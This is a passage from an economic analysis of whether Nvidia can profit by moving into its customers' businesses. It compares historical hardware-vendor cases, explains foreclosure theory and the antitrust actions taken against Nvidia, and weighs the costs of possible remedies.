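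Another study of Android, *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, found the opposite effect. After Google launched its Photos app in 2015, competing photography apps became 9.6% more likely to release a major update. The researchers attributed this to greater public interest in photo apps, which helped the whole category. Google's entry could plausibly do more for a growing market than for flashlight apps, which were already good enough.

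These studies are most relevant to the start-ups that host models on Nvidia's chips. If these start-ups behave like app developers, Nvidia's free serving software will push the weaker ones towards work that Nvidia doesn't do, while companies such as Together AI and Fireworks invest more to stay ahead. The studies' percentages won't apply to the AI chip market, because writing another app costs little and most app developers can't build their own phone operating system, whereas a hyperscaler that feels threatened can spend billions on its own chip.

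### What separates success from failure

The table compares the main cases by four conditions that seem to have mattered. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Company and move | Its market power | Customers' alternatives | Relevant skills | Restraint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, service bureaus | Very high | Few | Strong | Required by the decree | Lasted until the 1973 settlement |
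| Intel, chipsets and motherboards | High | Few for the fastest PCs | Strong | Supplied all PC makers, shared standards | Success |
| Intel, web hosting | None in hosting | Many | Weak | Hardly tested | Closed after less than three years |
| Intel, graphics cards | Low in graphics | Many | Moderate | None | Withdrew within months |
| ATI, graphics cards | Moderate | Many | Strong | Did not supply competing card makers | Market leader in 1998 and 1999 |
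| 3dfx, graphics cards | High only among gamers | Several | Moderate, bought with STB | Cut off former customers | Sold its assets and closed |
| Sun, HP and Cisco, clouds | None in cloud computing | Many | Weak | Cisco worked with partners | All closed |
| Lucent, lending | Moderate | Several | Weak | Little | Heavy losses |

Intel's two attempts at making boards are especially useful to compare because the same company made both, only four or five years apart. PC makers disliked its motherboards but put up with them because they needed the Pentium. Graphics-board makers disliked its cards too, but they could buy other chips and immediately did. A vendor can annoy its customers without losing them if they have no other supplier, and Nvidia's smaller customers are closer to that position than Google or Amazon.

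Market power in one product did not carry over to businesses that needed different skills. Intel dominated processors when it failed in web hosting, and Cisco was the leading maker of network equipment when it failed in cloud computing. Nvidia's engineers can apply what they already know to racks, networks and low-level software, as Intel's did to chipsets. Running a cloud or judging whether a borrower will repay uses much less of that knowledge.

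Restraint seems to matter most when customers can leave. ATI avoided selling chips to companies it competed with, while 3dfx turned its best customers into competitors almost immediately. A supplier with little competition may keep this year's orders without restraint, but its customers then have more reason to look for an alternative. Eight cases are too few to separate these effects properly, since the companies with the most market power also tended to have the most relevant skills.

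The sample is biased too. Suppose 40 hardware makers enter their customers' businesses and half of them succeed. If writers remember ten of the failures but only two of the successes, the failure rate will look like 83% instead of 50%. The collapse of 3dfx is memorable, particularly because Nvidia bought what was left. Intel's chipsets succeeded so completely that few people still think of them as a separate business. Companies that considered such a move and decided against it leave almost no record. IBM bought the cloud company SoftLayer in 2013 and still runs a cloud, but it rarely appears in lists of either failed or successful hardware clouds.

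Hindsight adds to the problem by making failures look predictable. Glaskowsky called the STB merger risky in January 1999, before its outcome was known. In the same article, he also expected S3 to recover from its slump, but S3's sales halved that year. Nvidia was only one of several companies he thought had solid prospects.

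## Can a vendor shut out rivals, and what have regulators done?

Economists call it foreclosure when a company denies rivals access to an input or to customers, or gives them worse terms. From the 1950s on, Aaron Director, Robert Bork and other scholars linked to the University of Chicago argued that a company with a monopoly in one product would usually gain nothing by foreclosing rivals in the next.

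### Why one monopoly can be enough

Suppose users will pay up to $10 for an hour of computing. Supplying the chip costs the vendor $2 an hour, and the clouds spend $3 on everything else. Competition keeps the clouds from making any extra profit, so the vendor can charge them $7 and make $5. If it drove out every cloud and did their work at the same cost, it would collect $10, spend $5 and still make $5.

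The vendor even benefits when the clouds become more efficient. If the clouds cut their costs to $2, the vendor can charge them $8 and make $6. It would lose money by replacing them with a less efficient cloud of its own.

This one-monopoly-profit argument made American courts and agencies more tolerant of vertical mergers from the late 1970s. But the argument assumes that no rival threatens the vendor's monopoly and that customers can trust the vendor to keep to the terms it offers.

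### When shutting out rivals pays

Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman showed in 2002 that a monopolist may want to control the next stage to protect its existing monopoly. A new chip needs software, and clouds willing to install it. If the vendor controls both, a rival has to supply them as well as the chip. Suppose the vendor in the example sells a billion hours a year for a profit of $5 billion, and a successful rival would cut that to $1 billion. Lowering the rival's chance of success from 50% to 30% is then worth $800 million a year, even if the vendor earns nothing from the clouds. US courts found in 2001 that Microsoft had illegally protected Windows in a similar way, by obstructing Netscape's browser and the Java language, which might have let programs run on any operating system.

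Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole showed in 1990 that a monopolist may be unable to collect the full monopoly profit without integrating. In the earlier examples, the vendor's chips cost it 20 each and users want 100 − P units at a price of P. The vendor would earn a maximum of 1,600 by selling 20 chips to each of two clouds, which would then charge users 60. But once the first cloud has paid for its 20 chips, the vendor can gain by secretly selling 30 to the second. The rental price then falls to 50. The vendor and the second cloud together make 900 on the second cloud's chips instead of 800, while the first cloud takes in 1,000 from chips it bought for 1,200.

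Clouds that expect this will pay less from the start. With two clouds, the vendor sells about 27 chips to each, users pay about 47, and the vendor's profit falls to 1,422. The vendor can restore the price of 60 and its profit of 1,600 by buying one cloud and refusing to supply the other. This merger raises the price users pay, unlike a merger that removes a double markup, which lowers it.

A neocloud faces the same risk, because the GPUs it buys this year lose value if Nvidia floods the market next year. The current shortage prevents that. Nvidia's revenue-sharing deals would also discourage oversupply, because a vendor that takes part of the rent and guarantees a minimum loses money when rents fall.

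A vendor can also profit by raising its rivals' costs without driving them out, as Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in 1983. If a rival chip does the same work for $20,000 but needs another $4,000 of programming, the vendor can charge up to $24,000 for its own. Raising the cost of that programming to $6,000 would let the vendor charge $26,000, bringing in $2 billion more on a million chips. This increases profit immediately, whereas selling below cost to ruin a rival means losing money now in the hope of higher prices later.

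### Ability, incentive and harm

Under its guidelines, the European Commission reviews a merger between companies at different stages of a supply chain by considering whether the merged company could foreclose rivals, whether it would gain by doing so, and whether competition would suffer. US agencies use much the same test. When no merger is involved, an authority usually has to prove that a dominant company has abused its position, which is harder than predicting that it might.

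Whether a vendor has an incentive to cut off a cloud depends largely on how much profit it loses to rival chips and how much it recovers through stakes in other clouds. Suppose a vendor makes $5 on each hour of chip use and cuts off a cloud that sells 100 hours. If users move 70 of those hours to other clouds with the vendor's chips and 30 to clouds with a rival's, the vendor loses $150. If the clouds with its chips make $1 an hour and the vendor owns 10% of them, it gets back $7. Even if it owned them completely, it would get back only $70, less than half of what it lost.

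During a shortage, though, the vendor can sell the withheld chips to someone else for the same price, so cutting off a customer costs it almost nothing.

**Software.** Nvidia can keep its CUDA libraries off other companies' chips, and its licence also restricts translating compiled programs for them. It has a strong incentive to do so, since helping AMD's customers would bring it no chip sales. The harm to competition is less certain, because the restrictions mainly affect small customers such as hospitals, and a rival that sells gigawatts of chips to OpenAI and Meta can survive without many of them.

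Nvidia's defence is that it pays for CUDA out of chip sales, so people who ran its libraries on AMD chips would get its work for free. That is a good reason to keep Nvidia's own libraries on its chips, but a much weaker reason to stop customers from translating programs they wrote themselves and compiled with CUDA.

**Scheduling tools.** When the European Commission applied its test to Run:ai in 2024, it found that Nvidia probably dominated the world market for data-centre GPUs, but that Run:ai did not have a significant position in scheduling software and customers had credible alternatives. This reasoning applies less well to Slurm, because most of the world's supercomputers use it. Nvidia would lose little by delaying Slurm's support for a competitor's new chip by a few months. But the harm would probably be modest, because large laboratories could install code from AMD without waiting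 for Nvidia to accept it. Nvidia can also fairly answer that it pays Slurm's developers and gives their work away.

Nvidia's ability to shut out rivals is greatest in chip supply, because a neocloud that loses its place in the queue has few other sources of comparable chips. Nvidia's share of roughly 86% doesn't prove this by itself, since, as Akimitsu notes, a company can also win a large share by being more efficient.

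A threat could do more damage than an actual refusal. In the earlier example, getting 10,000 new GPUs six months before most competitors was worth $131 million. If a neocloud feared losing that early access by ordering 1,000 GPUs from AMD, AMD would have to compensate it by $131,000 per GPU, several times what a GPU costs. There is no public evidence that Nvidia punishes customers this way, and Nvidia can defend a delay by saying that other customers' data centres were ready sooner.

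**Cloud financing.** Nvidia's guarantees make its chips cheaper to finance. On the earlier $75 million loan, a neocloud that paid 10% interest instead of 5.9% would owe about $2 million more a year. A rival without a guarantee would have to offset about $10 million in extra interest over five years on a $100 million cluster. AMD and Google can offer their own guarantees, but a start-up can't. Some deals also close off customers to rivals for a long time. The Ohio site reserved almost entirely for Nvidia's equipment will have more than half the capacity that all neoclouds combined expect to have installed by the end of 2026.

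The defence is strongest for financing, which helps neoclouds compete with the largest cloud companies. The same guarantee can therefore increase competition between clouds while reducing it between chip makers.

Nvidia seems to have taken the legal risk seriously. The Datatech Times' *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals over antitrust fears* (2026) reported that the company halted its revenue-sharing deals in late August, less than two months after introducing them. The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026) also mentioned worries about control, and LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reported that the financing could expose Nvidia to an antitrust suit.

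### Worse service instead of higher prices

A supplier that competes with its customers can slow down their service without changing its prices. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a supplier that sells access to an AI model and also has its own application, which competes with applications other developers build on the same model. The supplier chooses the quality of service each application gets, including its speed and the length of text it can handle.

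Worse service for rivals sends some of their users to the supplier's own application, but it also makes some rivals give up and stop paying for access. In Besanson's model, the supplier gives its own application better service than its rivals' if

α × m × S × (1 − S + s) > p × ρ × η / q.

On the left, α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the AI model, m is the supplier's profit margin on its own application, S is that application's market share, and s is each rival's share. On the right, p is the access fee, ρ is the chance that a rival is in the market, η is how strongly that chance depends on the service the rival gets, and q is the quality of that service. Discrimination therefore becomes more attractive as the supplier's own application gets more profitable, and less attractive as access fees rise or rivals find it easier to leave.

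In Besanson's economic model, a rival developer whose AI model runs slowly attracts fewer users, so it has less reason to spend money on the rest of its application. Besanson also considers a supplier that treats all developers well until they have built their products around its model, then lets the service get worse because leaving has become expensive.

Besanson ranks Google as the company with the most reason to discriminate, with a quality gap of 0.27 between its own service and its rivals' on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI is second, at 0.20. These numbers can't come from the published formula. With Besanson's values for Google (an α of 0.8, a margin of 0.4 and a quality cost of 1), the formula gives Google's own application a quality of at most 0.08 and rivals about 0.19, so Google would treat its rivals better than itself. Besanson calls the values illustrative, and the basic trade-off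 doesn't depend on them. But the ranking isn't evidence against any company, and neither is the paper's estimate that discrimination costs $35 billion to $95 billion a year, which relies on the same gaps.

A chip vendor can also make its service worse without raising its price, by delivering late, sending fewer engineers or leaving a software fault unrepaired. Outsiders would find this hard to detect. For AI models, Besanson proposes sending identical requests through a supplier's own application and through the access it sells, and repeating the test for months to distinguish deliberate discrimination from temporary overload. An auditor of chip deliveries couldn't make as controlled a comparison, because data centres differ in their equipment and in when they are ready to receive chips.

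Nvidia has a weaker incentive to mistreat clouds than a model developer has to mistreat applications. It makes most of its money from selling chips, which corresponds to a high access fee in Besanson's model, and only a little from the clouds it partly owns. The incentive would be stronger if Nvidia received a larger share of those clouds' revenue. The chip shortage also strengthens it, because a cloud that can't buy chips elsewhere will put up with poor service. Besanson's model leaves out the rivals that matter most to Nvidia. AMD doesn't need Nvidia's chips to compete, so Nvidia would have to hurt it through software or through their shared customers.

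### What authorities have formally done

| Authority | Subject | Formal steps | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission | Nvidia's purchase of Arm | Lawsuit, December 2021 | Nvidia abandoned the deal in February 2022 |
| French competition authority | Graphics-card sector; competition in AI | Raid, September 2023; opinion, June 2024 | Investigation nearly complete in July 2026 |
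| European Commission | Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai | Merger review | Approved without conditions, December 2024 |
| Chinese market regulator | Conditions on Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox | Preliminary finding of a breach, September 2025 | Said it would investigate further |

The Arm case is the clearest example of an authority using foreclosure theory against Nvidia. Arm designs processors that many of Nvidia's competitors license, and Nvidia had agreed to buy it for $40 billion. The Federal Trade Commission argued that Nvidia could withhold Arm's technology from those competitors, would profit from doing so, and would see confidential information they had given Arm. Nvidia dropped the deal before a court ruled.

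The French authority didn't name the company it raided, but the press soon identified it as Nvidia. In its 2024 opinion, the authority warned of possible price fixing, supply restrictions, unfair contracts and discrimination by chip suppliers. It also raised concerns about the industry's dependence on CUDA and Nvidia's investments in clouds such as CoreWeave. Such an opinion describes market risks without finding that anyone broke the law. In July 2026 the authority said its investigation was almost finished (Stanciuc, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*, 2026). On 4 December it helped host a meeting of the G7 countries' competition authorities on the key inputs for AI (Autorité de la concurrence, *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7*, 2026).

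The Run:ai review led to a dispute over who may examine small deals. Run:ai's revenue was too low for Nvidia to have to notify the Commission of the purchase, but Italy's competition authority can call in deals below its usual thresholds. It called in this one and referred it to the Commission. The EU's highest court had ruled shortly before, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that the Commission can't take a case from a national authority that has no power to review it. Italy had that power, but Nvidia argued that using it this way left companies unable to predict which deals would face a review. In January 2025 Nvidia asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision to take the case. Nvidia can't lose Run:ai through the lawsuit, because the Commission approved the purchase. The case matters more for future purchases of start-ups with valuable technology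 and few sales.

Of the regulators in the table, only China's has found that Nvidia broke a rule. When Nvidia bought the data-centre network maker Mellanox in 2020, the regulator made it promise not to force customers to buy GPUs and networking equipment together. Nvidia also had to supply both to China on fair terms and keep them working with competitors' products. In 2025 the regulator said Nvidia had violated these conditions and China's antimonopoly law, but it didn't explain how.

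US export controls may have made some of the promises impossible to keep, since they barred Nvidia from selling its best GPUs in China. The regulator also announced its finding during trade talks between the US and China. In November 2025 the White House said China had agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies, but it isn't clear from that what the regulator did about Nvidia. The finding may still be correct, but it is weak evidence of foreclosure until the regulator publishes its reasons.

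### What the Justice Department is reportedly investigating

Most public information about the US investigation comes from anonymous officials. According to Stan, the Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia began under President Biden and covers the company's deals, its stakes in other companies and whether it pressured chip buyers. The department has not publicly accused Nvidia of breaking the law. Nvidia has disclosed that regulators in several countries have asked about its investments in AI companies and how it allocates scarce chips.

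The department is also investigating whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal to avoid a merger review. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), citing *The New York Times*, says the department opened this inquiry soon after the deal and sent Nvidia a formal request for information. US law requires companies to notify the authorities of most large acquisitions, and an exclusive patent licence can count as one. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence, which generally doesn't. But the authorities must disregard a structure that a company chose to avoid notifying them, so Nvidia's motives matter. The department can also challenge a deal that nobody had to report. Nvidia called the Groq deal "a prime example of the American system working as designed".

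The questions about Hugging Face come earlier in the process, since Nvidia doesn't expect to complete the purchase until the first half of 2027. Stan reports that officials want to know whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals. Nvidia could, for example, list models tuned for its own GPUs above others without obviously breaking its promise to keep the site open.

Nvidia's plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI raised similar concerns. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, told Reuters in September 2025 that the investment could give Nvidia a reason to offer OpenAI's competitors worse terms. Nvidia has since invested in Anthropic too, which weakens that concern somewhat. Its stakes are also small, so it would profit little from favouring either lab and would have little reason to do so, unless the shortage let it do so without losing money.

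After Jensen Huang resigned in November, news coverage mixed together several Justice Department inquiries. 杨 (2026), in *美国司法部对英伟达启动多项调查*, relays a report by the news site Semafor that distinguished an antitrust inquiry into Nvidia from inquiries into two other companies, Megaspeed and Supermicro. Semafor found no sign that the department planned criminal charges against Nvidia or Huang. BFM Bourse reports in *Nvidia : Aucune enquête formelle du ministère américain sur Jensen Huang* that Huang has since returned as chief executive, and that the department had opened no formal investigation of him before President Trump intervened.

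### What remedies would cost

Akimitsu argues that antitrust law can't reach the most concentrated parts of the AI supply chain, such as chip packaging, because they are in other countries. It can reach Nvidia, an American company, but perhaps not quickly. The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for giving PC makers rebates on the condition that they bought almost all their processors from Intel. EU courts annulled the fine in 2022, and the Commission lost its final appeal in 2024, long after the market had changed. Besanson expects ordinary antitrust cases to take five to ten years and prefers standing rules on how a supplier must treat its customers, with a break-up only as a last resort.

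**Interoperability duties** could require little work or a great deal. A regulator could simply stop Nvidia from enforcing its ban on translating compiled programs. EU law already lets people decompile software when they need to make their own programs work with it, and overrides contracts that forbid this. It is unclear whether that right covers running a CUDA program on an AMD chip. Requiring Nvidia to make its libraries run well on competitors' chips would take far more work, because its engineers would have to tune them for hardware they didn't design. Someone would also have to judge whether they had tried hard enough. The Commission ordered Microsoft in 2004 to disclose how its server software communicated, but the free-software project Samba got usable documentation only after more than three years and further penalties.

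Forced openness can also change what a company charges. Xu and colleagues show that a model developer may keep its fee low so that customers gain experience with its model and stay. If a rule requires full openness and makes leaving too easy, the developer may stop trying to keep them and raise the fee. The resulting loss can outweigh the benefit of openness, though it may not when customers' experience is just as useful with a rival's model. Nvidia gives away CUDA for a similar reason, so it might charge for new libraries or spend less on them if they also helped AMD sell chips.

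**Non-discrimination** is harder to enforce when chips are scarce. If Nvidia had to fill half of every order, customers would order twice as many chips as they needed. If it had to fill orders in the sequence they arrived, the richest customers would place huge orders years ahead. A workable rule would probably let Nvidia favour customers whose data centres are ready, as long as it published its criteria and let an auditor check them. Besanson would allow small differences in service, partly because measurements are never exact.

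Equal treatment could also make clouds compete more on price and leave them less money to improve their services. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) found a similar effect among companies that adapt a shared AI model. Stronger price competition gave these companies less reason to pay for adapting the model, so consumers benefited only when computing or data preparation was expensive.

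**Separate accounts** would cost Nvidia little and show whether chip sales were paying for its models, serving software and cloud deals. But it is hard to decide what should count as a loss. Nvidia can reasonably call a free model marketing for its chips, while a company that sells models might call it unfair competition. Requiring each business to cover its own costs would settle the argument, but users would have to pay for software they now get free, and IBM's experience suggests such a rule can keep a double markup in place long after the danger to competition has passed.

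**Limits on shareholdings** would remove one reason for Nvidia to favour particular clouds. But on the borrowing terms described earlier, blocking a $2 billion investment could leave a neocloud with $8 billion less equipment if nobody else put up the money. Hyperscalers would gain most, because they can pay for their own data centres. A regulator could instead allow the investments but forbid Nvidia from attaching conditions about rival chips. That would work for share purchases, because a neocloud can spend the money on anyone's equipment. It would not work for Nvidia's promises to rent a neocloud's unsold capacity, because Nvidia has little use for AMD's GPUs.
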